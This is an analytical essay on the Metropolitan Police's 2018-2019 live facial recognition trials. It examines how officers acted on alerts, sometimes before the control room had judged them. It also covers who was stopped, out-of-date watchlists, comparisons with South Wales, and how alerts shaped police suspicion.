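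But for that reason, an officer can't use the measure to judge whether to believe an alert. In *Policing Uses of Live Facial Recognition in the United Kingdom*, Fussey and Murray (2020) also objected that it plays down the effect on people who are flagged, because it compares them with thousands of others who merely walked past. The Met still uses the measure in its 2026 deployment log.

In February 2020 the Met published its own evaluation of the trials, written with the National Physical Laboratory. According to *Face Recognition* (2024), a paper on when police use of the technology is proportionate, the evaluation recorded false alarms, the number of people officers engaged and the number of arrests at all ten deployments.

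The claim that the technology was "70% effective" came from a test with volunteers during the trials, though DIGIT reported the figure as the share of suspects that the cameras could identify. At each deployment the Met loaded a second watchlist, the "blue list", with pictures of police officers, technical staff and others involved in the trial, and sent some of them past the cameras. Like the 76% from the volunteer trial in Cardiff, the result estimates what share of listed people the system catches, which can't be worked out from the Essex team's count of alerts. Fussey and Murray did not object to testing with volunteers, but they criticised claims that merged the results with those from the live watchlist.

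The Met's evaluation also reported that differences in the algorithm's performance between ethnic groups were "not statistically significant". Fussey and Murray replied that officers had engaged only 28 people across all ten deployments, far too few for firm conclusions about demographic differences. In such a small sample, even a large difference could fail to reach statistical significance.

The National Physical Laboratory wrote that the trials indicated the technology would "help the MPS stop dangerous people and make London safer". The researchers Yeung and Li, quoted by Computer Weekly, objected that the laboratory gave no concrete evidence for this conclusion. The error rates could not have supplied that evidence, because they measure how well the system and its operators recognise people, and a force could improve all of them without reducing crime.

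## When officers moved before the alert had been judged

The error rates for London don't show whether officers acted before an alert had been judged. An operator was supposed to judge each alert before the intervention team went after the person. Fussey and Murray found that officers sometimes set off while colleagues were still comparing the two faces, and sometimes stopped people whom the control room had decided to leave alone. They saw this as part of a "presumption to intervene", a tendency to stop the flagged person even when the alert was doubtful or nobody had yet judged it.

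Operators accepted every alert at first, so it hardly mattered who had the final say. They judged all five eligible alerts at Stratford credible, some immediately, as well as the first two in Soho. The first rejection came at 13:28 on 17 December 2018, when the software matched a passer-by to a much older woman on the watchlist. Operators were more willing to overrule the software after that. Of the 35 alerts from that first rejection onwards, officers rejected 16 and acted on 19.

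### Disagreement in the van

A second operator in the van could catch a mistake, but the two could also disagree, and they had very little time to settle it.

At 13:00 on 18 December, the software flagged someone in Leicester Square with a score of 0.63. Two operators were watching the same screen and could not enlarge the picture. One left the van at once to find the person. The other kept comparing the faces and decided that, on balance, they did not match, because the ages looked too far apart. The radios were working badly, and by then the officer who had left the van had stopped the person. An identity check confirmed the match, and the police arrested the person.

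Although the officer who rushed was right and the one who took time to think was wrong, Fussey and Murray thought rushing was a bad example to follow. They argued that officers who acted this way all day would probably have misplaced their trust in the algorithm, because every other alert had been incorrect or judged not credible. That slightly overstates the case, since the team had lost two people in the crowd before anyone could check them. But in two of the alerts that operators rejected, the software had matched people of different genders, so an officer who ran after every alert would have stopped some people who were plainly not on the list.

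Eight weeks later, at 15:27 on 14 February 2019 in Romford, the software flagged a woman with a score of 0.56. The officers in the van could not agree whether to stop her, but they radioed for an intervention. According to the researchers' log, a policy had developed of intervening when opinion in the van was split. The team lost the woman in the crowd, and the operators then decided that she was not the person on the watchlist.

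Intervening on a split vote is hard to reconcile with the Met's own standard, the balance of probability. If one operator thinks a match is 60% likely and the other thinks it is 20% likely, their average is 40%, below the 50% mark. The trial's record gave no reason to favour the higher estimate, since most stops turned out to be mistaken. Intervening still makes sense if missing a wanted person is much worse than stopping the wrong one. That view is defensible when the person is wanted for serious violence, but the Met had set a different test.

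Fussey and colleagues reported that when London officers disagreed about whether to intervene, they always decided to, while officers in South Wales did not always do so. They didn't say how many disagreements there were in either place. The difference may arise partly because a dominant operator in the South Wales vans left less room for open disagreement, and because there was not always a team to send.

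South Wales officers could also act too soon. Davies and colleagues described operators who sent a team after someone and then realised the match was false. Officers invited the people they had stopped into the van to see the two pictures and the equipment. This narrows the contrast between the forces, but London officers habitually treated doubt as a reason to stop someone, and the Cardiff researchers did not find the same habit in South Wales.

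### Descriptions sent while operators were deciding

Operators in London sometimes radioed a description to the street while they were still working out whether the faces matched. At 11:20 on 31 January 2019, in Romford, the software flagged a woman with a score of 0.57. The handheld device was not working properly, so the team relied on a description of a woman in a black coat with a fur hood. It was the coldest day of the winter, and they could not pick her out. The operators in the van kept discussing the match after the search had begun and eventually decided it was probably wrong, and Fussey and Murray thought they were probably right.

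This alert and the one that divided the operators in the van two weeks later are both among the 26 credible ones. In both cases the operators rejected the match, but only after the team had lost the person. If the team had been quicker, it would have stopped two women whom the operators were about to rule out.

According to Fussey and Murray, every time operators sent a description before they had finished deliberating, officers tried to stop the person. This is one of their main reasons for describing a presumption. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they did not say how many times this happened, and only these two cases are clear in their log. Still, it suggests that no officer on the street took an early description as a request to wait. When a message gives only a person's appearance, officers have to guess whether to watch or stop them, and Fussey and Murray wanted the force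 to make the difference clear.

### Alerts on the street

The Met had issued tablets to its intervention teams at Stratford and in Soho, but the tablets often failed and officers made little use of them. For Romford, it replaced them with smartphone-sized devices. These received each alert when the control room did, so the intervention teams and the control room officers began judging it at the same time.

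The devices were meant to show the team a picture of the person they were looking for, which would have been useful in the case of the fur hood, and to provide a second check. The control room would decide first, and an officer on the street would then compare the watchlist picture with the person in front of them. The officer would have the advantage of seeing the person's height, build and age, when the operators often had only a tightly cropped face.

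Fussey and Murray wrote that using the devices for a second check matched the practice in South Wales. It may have matched the plan, but the app there never worked properly, so Romford was the first real test of the idea in either trial.

The second check was meant to give street officers another chance to turn down a bad match, but those with handhelds never rejected a match that the control room had accepted. They had few opportunities, because the control room accepted only ten alerts over the two days in Romford, and the devices failed for two of them. Four of the other eight led to stops of the wrong person, which street officers could have prevented by rejecting the match.

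On 14 February, officers used the devices to start interventions of their own. They made the decisive choice in five stops, all between 15:28 and 17:12.

The first case came one minute after the split vote, when the software flagged someone with a score of 0.60. Staff in the van were still busy with the woman their team was about to lose. An officer with a handheld saw the alert and stopped the person, who was not on the watchlist. Fussey and Murray give two accounts. In their log, they write that the staff in the van had no capacity to deal with the alert or radio it through. In their discussion of the incident, they write that the control room had judged the match and discarded it. The log is probably right because its explanation is more specific. In either case, the officer acted without the control room's agreement.

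At 16:00, the software flagged someone with a score of 0.56. Staff in the van rejected the match, but the street team stopped the person anyway, and this time the identity check confirmed the match. At 16:16, officers stopped another person while staff in the van were still deliberating. The software had matched that person to two watchlist records, for separate offences, with scores of 0.61 and 0.57. This match was also correct, and both stops ended in arrest. The two remaining stops, of a schoolboy at 16:31 and another person at 17:12, were mistakes. Control room staff rejected both matches, but in the boy's case only after officers had stopped him.

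Fussey and Murray wrote that street officers "frequently" overruled decisions not to intervene. Their own evidence contains at most four such cases, and not all of them were overrulings. Officers stopped the boy before the control room had decided, and the van may never have judged the 15:28 alert. That leaves two reasonably clear cases, at 16:00 and 17:12. The control room rejected six other alerts the same afternoon, and nobody on the street pursued them.

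The devices still greatly increased the number of people police tried to stop. The control room accepted four of that day's 15 eligible alerts, including the one on which the operators in the van disagreed. Officers on the street decided to act on five more, so police tried to stop nine people in all. Some of the increase might have happened without the devices, because the operators had not reached a decision on the 16:16 alert and may not have looked at the one at 15:28.

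The street officers' judgement appeared no worse than the control room's, although the numbers are too small to be sure. Two of the street officers' five stops were correct. The control room's four decisions led to three completed stops, one of them correct. The Met also used some "super-recognisers", officers it considered unusually good at matching faces, in these deployments, but it put them on the street and not in the control room, where comparing faces was the main job. The log doesn't record whether super-recognisers made any of the five street decisions. In any case, the Forensic Science Regulator, who oversees standards for scientific evidence, had found that their work did not rest on a scientifically validated method.

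### What the handhelds showed below the threshold

The handhelds showed a list of possible watchlist matches, with the highest score at the top. They did not apply the control room's threshold of 0.55, so the list included some records that scored too low to set off an alert in the van.

A threshold limits how many resemblances an officer has to consider. An operator in the van had to decide whether a passer-by was a particular person on the watchlist. An officer holding the device could reject the first picture and then find a better resemblance further down the list. Each extra picture could reveal a match that the algorithm had ranked too low, but it also gave the officer another chance to mistake a lookalike for a match.

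All five alerts that led to street-led stops had also reached the threshold in the control room, so none of those stops depended on a lower score. But the log omits matches that officers made independently on their handhelds, so it does not show whether anyone was stopped because of a record below 0.55. The devices could also photograph someone who had not passed the main cameras and compare the image with the watchlist. Fussey and Murray noted that independent matches were an issue only at Romford, but they did not publish a count.

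They also thought that broken tablets had probably kept street officers from overruling the control room in Soho. That is possible, as operators there rejected eight alerts over two days. However, the first day at Romford is evidence against this. Officers had the new devices, with some faults, and nobody on the street pursued the two eligible alerts that the control room rejected. All the overriding took place in one afternoon, so it could reflect the habits of the officers on duty as much as the effect of the equipment.

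### Distance, radios and boredom

Officers often acted early because the person was walking away. Fussey and colleagues argued that placing teams close to the cameras, as the Met did at Stratford, gave officers less time to decide and encouraged them to intervene. An officer who is a few steps from someone who may be wanted for a violent offence will probably lose the chance to stop them by waiting.

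Standing close to the cameras did not always help officers catch the person either. On the second day at Stratford, the software matched a woman to a watchlist entry for serious firearms offences. The officers were too near the cameras, and by the time they reacted she had walked into the busy shopping centre behind them. She was found again using the centre's security cameras, and the identity check showed that she was the wrong person.

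At later deployments, the Met paid more attention to where its teams stood. In Romford, it chose a site that suited the intervention teams over the place with the most recorded offences. But most of the early interventions happened at the second Romford deployment, so better positions did not solve the problem once officers had working handhelds.

Radio failures had a more direct effect. During two deployments, the radio repeatedly stopped working inside the van. The operator who ran across Leicester Square on 17 December had first tried to radio a request for a stop, then leaned out of the van and tried again. By the time he gave up and ran, the passer-by had crossed almost the whole square. The match had scored 0.57 and looked plausible at a glance. When officers looked at the pictures again afterwards, they saw that only the man on the watchlist had moles on his face and that the two men's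 eyes were different colours.

A working radio might not have prevented this mistake, because the operator decided to ask for a stop before he reached for it. But he would have stayed in the van with the pictures in front of him, and he might have noticed the eyes and called his colleagues off. Nobody else was left to do that once he started running.

Crowds made the choice harder because officers who waited could lose the person. On 18 December, the software flagged a blond man in his twenties only as he reached the bottom edge of the picture, after he had crossed the cameras' whole field of view without setting off an alert. This left the operators little time to judge the match. They deliberated and decided to intervene, but could not find him among the Christmas shoppers.

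Alerts also tended to come in bunches. On 14 February, the van received three within four minutes, so the one at 15:28 was left to the officers on the street. At other times, hours passed without an alert. The firearms match at Stratford was the only one in ten hours, and Fussey and Murray described bored control room staff who suddenly became busy. Fussey and colleagues suggested that after a long, dull period, officers might welcome an alert and be more inclined to act on it.

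The times in the log allow a rough test of the boredom theory for Soho and Romford. Officers acted on six of the seven eligible alerts that came more than an hour after the previous one, and on half of the 28 that came sooner. This is weak support for the theory, because four of the six alerts were correct and the other two people disappeared in the crowd. Officers may have acted on these alerts because the faces matched. The Stratford stop fits the theory better, but operators there had also accepted all four alerts at the shorter first deployment, so they seem to have been ready to believe the software whether or not they were bored. Fussey and Murray only proposed that future trials should measure the effect.

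### How many interventions began too early

Officers tried to stop 26 people across the six deployments. In six cases, someone clearly acted before the control room had decided or against its decision. Another three cases are borderline.

| Alert | Score | What officers did | Control room's view | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Clear cases** | | | | |
| Soho, 18 December, 13:00 | 0.63 | One operator left the van | Still deliberating, leaning towards rejection | Correct |
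| Romford, 14 February, 15:28 | 0.60 | Street officer made the stop | No capacity to judge it, or rejected | Incorrect |
| Romford, 14 February, 16:00 | 0.56 | Street officers made the stop | Rejected | Correct |
| Romford, 14 February, 16:16 | 0.61 and 0.57 | Street officers made the stop | Still deliberating | Correct |
| Romford, 14 February, 16:31 | 0.56 | Street officers made the stop | Rejected after the stop | Incorrect |
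| Romford, 14 February, 17:12 | 0.57 | Street officers made the stop | Rejected | Incorrect |
| **Borderline cases** | | | | |
| Soho, 17 December, 14:22 | 0.57 | Operator ran after the man | Same operator accepted it almost instantly | Incorrect |
| Romford, 31 January, 11:20 | 0.57 | Team searched from a description | Rejected after the search failed | Lost |
| Romford, 14 February, 15:27 | 0.56 | Team searched after a split vote | Rejected after the search failed | Lost |

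Of the three borderline cases, the man in Leicester Square is the weakest example of officers moving before an alert had been judged, because an operator did judge that alert, however hastily. The woman in the fur hood is the strongest, because the search started while people in the van were still discussing her. The split vote could be counted either way, since the officers had not agreed that the match was credible but had agreed on a rule for what to do next, and they followed it.

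Early interventions therefore made up between 23% and 35% of the 26 attempts. "Often" is too strong for the trial as a whole but fair for the last deployment, where five of the nine attempts were clear cases and a sixth was borderline. The other five deployments together had one clear case and two borderline ones in 17 attempts.

The true number could be higher. The log does not give the time of each radio message, and it records "some deliberation" before two other searches in Soho but not whether the team had already started looking. It also omits any stops that officers made from their handhelds alone.

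Much of the difference between London's 62% acceptance rate and the 46% at the Six Nations in South Wales came from officers outside the van. If the five street-led stops are not counted as acceptances, London's rate falls to 50% (21 of 42). The operators in the two forces then accepted alerts at fairly similar rates, even though London used a lower threshold and so probably saw weaker matches.

Stops were not wrong more often when officers acted early. Three of the six clear cases of early action were correct, compared with five of the 16 other completed stops. There are too few cases to justify recommending haste, but they don't support an objection based on error rate. The objection to acting early is that the Met had given the control room the job of filtering out bad matches, and in these cases its judgement came too late or made no difference.

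### Watching someone without stopping them

Officers had a reasonable defence for moving early, because the team could keep the person in sight while the operators gained "thinking time". Fussey and Murray, who used that phrase, accepted that there might be sound operational reasons for doing this. Officers did lose four of the 26 people they went after. Moving early did not always prevent this, as two of the four were the women in Romford whose descriptions had gone out before the operators had reached a decision.

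Fussey and Murray suggested that officers could follow or watch the person while the control room judged the alert, and stop them only if operators accepted the match. They also wanted the Met to place its cameras and teams to give operators as much time as possible, even if this made people harder to intercept. They thought the rights of the people flagged should come before operational convenience, especially since most completed identity checks had shown the match to be wrong.

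This would have kept the main benefit of an early start without requiring an innocent person to produce identification. But being followed by police is still an intrusion, even if the person never notices. The people in the van would also need a reliable way to call the officers off, which they did not have in Leicester Square.

A rule that gave the control room the final decision would also have let some wanted people go. On 14 February, it would have prevented the mistaken stops at 16:31 and 17:12, and probably the one at 15:28. It would also have prevented the correct stop at 16:00, and the one at 16:16 would have depended on what the staff in the van decided. In Soho, the operator who stayed behind was about to reject the only match that an identity check confirmed that day. Requiring the staff in the van and the officers on the street to agree would have had the same results, because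 the street officers never rejected a match that the van staff had accepted.

The Met would therefore have avoided two or three wrongful stops but missed two or three arrests. Whether that would have been better depends on what the people arrested were wanted for and how officers treated those they stopped by mistake.

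## What happened to the people who were stopped

In London, officers stopped 22 people because of an alert and arrested eight of them. These were not quite the same people as the eight correct matches. Officers let one correctly matched person go, and they arrested one person whom the software had matched wrongly. The log kept by Fussey and Murray gives these outcomes:

| Identity check | What followed | People |
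| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct match | Arrest | 6 |
| Correct match | Arrest for a lesser offence than the one on the watchlist | 1 |
| Correct match | No action, because police no longer wanted the person | 1 |
| Incorrect match | Arrest for an unrelated matter | 1 |
| Incorrect match | No arrest recorded | 13 |

### The script and the identity check

The Met's script had officers give people a leaflet and ask for their name to check the alert. It was polite and allowed that the alert might be wrong, but it did not require officers to tell people whom the software had taken them for or whether they were free to leave.

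The leaflet probably didn't help much. The version for Stratford and Romford, where 18 of the 22 stops took place, had less information about the purpose of the cameras and the people police were looking for than the leaflets for Soho and the 2017 Notting Hill Carnival. It included an email address for questions, but police told the researchers that hardly anyone used it.

Officers asked people who did not produce an identity document to give their fingerprints on a mobile scanner. At one of the Romford deployments, someone refused to do this in the street. Officers could arrest a person who refused and take them to a police station for more checks.

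This made the request for a name much harder to refuse than the script suggested. A person the software had misidentified could face arrest for declining to prove the mistake. In later deployments, showing documents may not always have ended a stop. Big Brother Watch's *Met Police face major legal challenge over use of live facial recognition* reports that officers kept demanding Shaun Thompson's fingerprints and threatened him with arrest after he had shown them several documents.

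### A schoolboy in Romford

On 14 February 2019, street officers stopped a 14-year-old boy in school uniform before the control room had judged the alert. Five plain-clothes officers surrounded him about 20 metres from the van and led him by the wrists into a side street. He was visibly distressed. The identity check showed he was not the person on the watchlist. A woman then began shouting at the officers about how they were treating children.

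This is the best documented of the 22 stops because one of the Essex researchers watched it from close by and later reviewed video of it. Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, also saw footage and spoke to the boy's mother, who was furious. Carlo's account differs in some details. She counted four officers instead of five, and said they had searched the boy and "dragged" him by his wrists. She added that the boy now had a "completely negative view of the police". But both accounts agree that several men in plain clothes took hold of a child because of a possible match that nobody in the van had accepted.

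It is hard to say how typical this was, because for most of the other stops the log records the result of the identity check and little about how officers behaved. Campaigners complained that some of those stops were heavy-handed too. But the researchers also saw uniformed officers patiently calm confrontations with the public, and regularly saw them explain the cameras at length.

In discussions with the researchers afterwards, senior officers seemed well aware of how serious such incidents were and accepted that the force had to change how its teams approached people in future deployments. More than one said that police culture made it difficult for senior ranks to tell uniformed officers how to act on the street. Fussey and Murray thought the mixture of ranks and specialisms in these operations was part of the problem.

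That explanation doesn't quite fit the boy's case, because the officers who led him away were in plain clothes, but it does suggest that a script could have only a limited effect. The force had told officers what to say, but some of its commanders doubted how far they could direct what officers did. Romford was the last of the ten deployments, so the researchers couldn't see whether anything changed afterwards.

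### Stopped twice at Stratford

At the first Stratford deployment, in June 2018, a separate police team was running a knife arch (a walk-through metal detector) near the facial recognition cameras. Officers there thought a man had reacted suspiciously to the arch. They carried out a "stop and account", in which police ask someone to explain their actions or presence, and concluded that he had done nothing wrong.

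Minutes later, he walked past the cameras and set off a false alert. The operators judged it credible, and a different team stopped him and made him show identification a second time.

Neither stop was necessarily long or unpleasant, and each team had its own reason for making one. But the man was in effect accused twice in a few minutes, even though he had satisfied the first team. Those officers had already seen his identification, so a radio call between the two operations might have spared him the second check. In a count of wrong matches, this appears as one mistaken stop, the same as any other.

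### Entries that were out of date

Two of the eight correct matches involved people whose watchlist entries were out of date. At 13:20 on 17 December 2018 in Soho, the software matched a man whom the Met's warrant database listed as wanted for serious violent offences. He told the officers that the courts had already dealt with those offences. They checked the Police National Computer, which had more recent information, and found he was now wanted for malicious communications, an offence that covers messages meant to cause distress. They arrested him for that instead.

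From December 2018, the Met limited its "wanted" category to people wanted for violent offences, and it used the seriousness of those offences to justify scanning everyone who walked past. Fussey and Murray thought malicious communications were unlikely to have put the man on the list. That is a problem for the Met's justification, although police could hardly let a wanted man go once they had found him.

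An arrest could also follow a completely wrong match. About two hours earlier, officers had stopped someone whose score was 0.55, the lowest that could set off an alert. The fingerprint scanner showed that this was not the person on the watchlist, but that police wanted them for something else, which would not have qualified for the list. Officers made an arrest. A stop meant to test the alert had become a general check for outstanding offences. The software had picked this person out by mistake, so the arrest is not evidence that it can find people on the list, though some people will see the arrest as a useful bonus.

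Short summaries of the results can omit these details. The Independent's *Police stop people for covering their faces from facial recognition camera* reported that police had arrested two people "wanted for violent offences" after a trial in December. If these were the two correct matches in Soho, that description fits the watchlist better than the arrests, since one of the two was the man wanted for malicious communications.

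The other out-of-date entry belonged to a 15-year-old boy. The cameras in Romford flagged him on 31 January 2019 with a score of 0.69, one of the highest in the trial, even though the live image was blurred. Officers stopped and questioned him. The match was correct, but the justice system had dealt with his case after the Met compiled the watchlist. Fussey and Murray recorded that officers took no action, while The Independent reported that police arrested him on suspicion of robbery and then released him. The researchers had checked their log with the Met's evaluators, which makes their version somewhat more likely. His entry evidently stayed on the system, because he later set off the repeat alert that the researchers left out of their count.

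The way the Met made its watchlists made such errors likely. Staff had to copy details by hand between databases that were updated at different speeds, and they compiled the Soho list nearly two weeks before the cameras went up. In its data protection assessment for Soho, the Met promised a review no more than two days before the operation. Either nobody carried out that review or the reviewers missed the man's entry. The Met removed the promise from the assessment before the Romford operation.

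Because some watchlist entries were out of date, at most six of the 22 stops (27%, not 36%) found someone police still wanted for the reason given on the watchlist.

### Arrests in Romford without an alert

Police made eight arrests at the first Romford deployment, but by Fussey and Murray's count only two came from camera alerts. The Independent put the number at three, including the 15-year-old. One of the other six was of a person who lowered their hood to hide their face as they passed the cameras. An officer thought this was suspicious, photographed the person with a handheld device and got a match to someone wanted for a serious offence. Two people ran down a side street after passing the information boards, and another avoided the van. Officers searched all three and arrested them for drug offences. The last two were suspected shoplifters whom security guards had caught in a nearby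 shopping centre. An officer from the deployment used a handheld device to check whether they were on the watchlist. They were not, but the officer arrested them over the alleged shoplifting. Officers also photographed a man who had covered part of his face, found no match and fined him £90 for disorder. Carlo said the man had shown his identification and sworn at officers who were being aggressive, while the police said he had become aggressive and made threats. The arrests took so many officers off the street that the Met ended the deployment early.

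### Calmer encounters in South Wales

The Cardiff researchers, Davies and colleagues, described much friendlier encounters between intervention teams and the public. They found these "almost always amicable" and saw nobody refuse to give a name or show identification. Officers explained how the system had picked the person out and what offence the alert concerned. If the match was wrong, they invited the person into the van to see the two pictures side by side and thanked them for their time. Some people joked about it or agreed that they looked like the person on the list.

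Showing the police photograph to someone stopped by mistake was sensible, because it let them see why the mistake had happened. The drawback was that officers were showing a member of the public a photograph of somebody else, on a screen that could also display the offence.

Operators told the researchers about two less happy encounters. In one, officers stopped a woman in her early twenties after a match with a woman of about 50, and she was upset that anyone had confused them. Operators in Soho had rejected their first match because of a similar discrepancy. In the other, a man left after a mistaken stop but later came back to the van, worried that police would keep stopping him. His worry was reasonable, because someone who resembles a watchlist picture at one deployment will probably still resemble it at the next.

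People whom the system identified correctly were sometimes removed or arrested. At the Kasabian concert in Cardiff in December 2017, where the watchlist targeted phone thieves, two suspects had to leave the venue. Officers arrested a third man for going equipped to steal after a search found him wearing a women's swimsuit, which pickpockets use to hold stolen phones.

Several differences could explain the contrast with London, but the two studies can't show which ones do. Many of the Welsh deployments took place at rugby matches and concerts, while the Essex team observed deployments in shopping areas on ordinary weekdays. People on a day out may take a mistake more lightly than a boy in school uniform would. The Welsh officers also gave a fuller explanation than the London script required.

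The number of officers and what they wore may also have mattered. A Welsh intervention team usually consisted of two officers, and at the boxing match they were in uniform. Two officers in uniform are less alarming than the five in plain clothes who stopped the schoolboy, although his case is only one stop. The later London watchlists focused on violent offences, whereas the Welsh ones also included suspected pickpockets and people who posed no immediate threat. Officers who expect to meet a violent suspect have some reason to arrive in greater numbers.

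The difference may be partly due to who was watching. Staff from Liberty and Big Brother Watch stood on the street at almost all the London deployments and looked out for bad stops. In Cardiff, the researchers moved between several vans or covered an event alone, and they did not see either of the two unhappy encounters themselves, so others may have gone unreported.

Funding, which came through the police in Wales but not in London, is a weaker explanation. A team that depends on a force might describe its officers more kindly, but the Cardiff researchers included the two complaints, which they could easily have left out. A more serious limitation is that neither team interviewed the people stopped as part of its research. "Amicable" was the observers' impression, and someone who jokes with the police after a mistaken stop may just want to get away.

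## How an alert became a reason for suspicion

At the London deployments that the Essex team observed, officers stopped 14 people because the software had matched their faces to somebody else's police record. An officer who stops a stranger usually starts from something the stranger did or a witness said, but these officers started from a list, a camera and a similarity score. In their joint paper, Fussey and colleagues examined how this affects police suspicion. They focused on how officers used the technology in the two trials, not on whether the police should use it. They concluded that LFR had provided a new source for an old kind of suspicion. Officers could still choose whether, when and how to use their powers, but they and their planners now exercised this discretion at more points.

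### Discretion and the usual suspects

In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers who studied police patrols found that the law left a great deal to officers' judgement. An officer who finds two teenagers drinking in a park can take the alcohol away, call their parents, warn them or walk past. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick concluded in 1966 that officers on the street nearly always had the final say over whom they enforced the law against, when and how. The legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis wrote in 1971 about the unfairness this could cause, since another officer might treat the same teenagers quite differently.

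Fussey and colleagues were particularly interested in Davis's analysis of how rules can create discretion as well as limit it. A rule that allows searches only on "reasonable suspicion" stops officers from searching everyone, but someone still has to decide what is reasonable. They thought facial recognition software affected officers in much the same way.

In 1969 the sociologist David Matza distinguished incidental suspicion, which rests on evidence about a particular crime, from bureaucratic suspicion, which rests on a person's place in police records. Suppose a burglar drops a glove in a chemist's shop. Detectives would be acting on incidental suspicion if they traced the glove to a former employee who had kept a key, and on bureaucratic suspicion if they began by visiting every convicted burglar in the district. According to Fussey and colleagues, bureaucratic suspicion is far more routine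 in real police work, although detective fiction favours the incidental kind.

Police have a reason to start with known burglars, who are more likely than their neighbours to have broken into a shop. But this practice means the same people keep attracting police attention, whether or not anything connects them to the latest crime. Matza thought it also led officers to see those people as different from everyone else, whatever the evidence.

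### From a police record to a person on the pavement

An officer on patrol can become suspicious of anybody, but only someone who resembles a watchlist image can set off an LFR alert. The staff who compile the watchlist therefore decide in advance whose faces the cameras will look for. Fussey (2025), in *Facial recognition*, pointed out that people walking past cannot know whether they are on the list, even if the cameras are in plain view.

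Both forces gave themselves wide discretion over whom to put on their watchlists. The Met's documents allowed it to list people to support "ongoing policing activity with regards to a specific problem or location", which could cover almost anyone. In Soho, there were attempts to add local "characters" known for antisocial behaviour. While planning one London trial, some officers wanted to include everyone in the city who was wanted by the police, more than 23,700 people. Fussey and colleagues thought such a list would probably have failed basic human rights tests. Some of the Met's 2026 lists are not much shorter, with over 18,000 images.

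Matza's idea fits some of these lists better than others. South Wales Police's suspicion was plainly bureaucratic when it listed suspected pickpockets as a precaution before a concert. Suspicion of someone wanted on a warrant for assault is different, because evidence usually links that person to a particular assault. Fussey and colleagues partly addressed this difference by noting that neither force always distinguished clearly between people who were "of interest" and people who were "wanted". Later evidence supports their account of how police choose the images. According to Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion*, senior officers told a House of Lords committee in December 2023 that they selected people by the crime category attached to their photograph, without assessing the threat each person posed in the circumstances. Police can therefore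 compile a list bureaucratically even if they have good evidence against each person on it.

Watchlists also draw mainly on custody photographs, and police forces have kept many pictures of people they arrested but never charged. In 2012, the High Court ruled that it was unlawful to hold pictures of unconvicted people on the same terms as those of convicted people. Ten years later, Computer Weekly reported, a chief constable warned colleagues that police might be unlawfully keeping an estimated 19 million images. People whose pictures are in the database are easier to add to a watchlist, though they are not added automatically. Fussey and colleagues also noted that police attention falls disproportionately on young people and ethnic minorities, so a watchlist built from arrest records can reproduce existing biases.

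The software picks out a face first, and the operator in the van may never have noticed the passer-by without the alert. On an ordinary patrol, an officer notices a face or some odd behaviour and then decides whether to act. Fussey and colleagues compared officers who receive alerts to "intermediaries", who interpret and act on a suggestion that came before any intuition of their own.

The alert also encourages suspicion by showing the passer-by's face next to a picture of someone the police are looking for. A wrong match briefly links the passer-by to somebody else's record, as happened to the woman at Stratford whom the software matched to an entry for serious firearms offences.

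Fussey and colleagues called this effect "framing and priming". Their evidence comes from watching and listening to officers, with no comparison group who saw the same pairs of faces without an alert. Some officers may also be hard to prime. In *Policing faces*, Urquhart and Miranda (2021) drew on the views of 26 frontline officers and described scepticism about the technology.

### Colours, offences and scores

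South Wales Police colour-coded its watchlists, and each alert showed the colour. In the glossary by Davies and colleagues, red meant high-priority people wanted on warrants, and amber meant suspects in current investigations. Green marked the Champions League list of people who posed no immediate threat. During the Champions League deployment, the researchers recorded that operators were concerned when they could not find someone whose alert was red.

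An urgent colour can reasonably affect whether officers stop someone. If they believe that missing a dangerous person is nine times as bad as stopping the wrong one, it makes sense to act on any match with more than a 10% chance of being right. But neither the colour nor the offence listed on the screen is evidence that the passer-by is the person they were matched to. Officers who badly want to check a match may start to overestimate how likely it is to be right.

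Similarity scores are more relevant because they measure likeness. In South Wales, operators read high scores aloud despite instructions to ignore them. Fussey and colleagues report that in London a high score tipped the decision towards pursuing someone in "several instances", but they did not count them.

The scores from Soho and Romford are consistent with this. Officers acted on seven of the nine eligible alerts that scored 0.60 or more (78%), but on 14 of the 28 that scored less (50%). However, six of those seven matches were correct, so, as in Cardiff, the officers may simply have seen a genuine likeness.

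Researchers can separate the effect of a score from that of a real likeness by assigning scores at random. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) describes an experiment by psychologists at Towson University in the United States. In it, 149 people compared a picture of a criminal with three possible matches, all lookalikes whom the researchers presumed to be innocent. Each face carried a confidence score of 98, 90 or 84. Participants believed that software had calculated the scores, but the researchers had shuffled them. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the likeness of the face scored 98 at 4.21 on average, compared with 3.58 for the face scored 90 and 3.20 for the face scored 84.

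In a second task, with different faces, the researchers replaced the scores with invented details about each man's past. Participants thought whichever man was said to have convictions for similar crimes looked most like the criminal, and they picked him as the culprit most often. The offence label in the South Wales vans may therefore have made the two faces look more alike, as well as making a stop seem worthwhile.

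Only 21 of the participants passed the researchers' attention check. The size of the effect may also be different in a police van, because the participants were members of the public, had no time limit, and were doing a search after a crime. But expertise may not protect people from this kind of influence. The same article cites a study in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

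Hiding the scores might not solve the problem either. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) describes an experiment in which people compared faces with help from a highly accurate system. They were equally accurate whether they saw its score or only its verdict, but those who saw only the verdict were more inclined to answer "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. An alert without a score is similar to a verdict alone. With a score, an operator can at least see when a match only just reached the threshold, which is a reason to be careful.

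### Where the discretion went

Fussey and colleagues sorted the influences on an alert into organisational, system and operator factors, a scheme they took from the Cardiff evaluation. Organisational factors include the force's policies and where it puts the cameras. System factors cover the equipment, its settings and the watchlist. Operator factors are the judgements people make once an alert appears. They found that police officers made choices in all three categories that affected who was stopped.

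The Met began choosing a site in Stratford by looking at crime figures, which showed that the borough had London's fourth-highest rate of violence and fifth-highest rate of robbery. But the Met put the cameras at the Westfield shopping centre, almost half a mile from the worst hotspot, partly because the equipment was easier to install there. Yeung and Li (2025), in *From ‘wild west’ to ‘responsible’ AI testing ‘in-the-wild’*, added that senior local officers attributed much of the crime that worried them to homeless people, very few of whom spent time in the shopping centre.

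In Soho, the Met justified the deployments by pointing to crime and late-night disorder connected with the area's nightlife. But the cameras worked badly in low light, so the police ran them during the day and scanned Christmas shoppers. Fussey and colleagues explained such decisions with the idea of affordances, the actions that a tool makes possible or invites.

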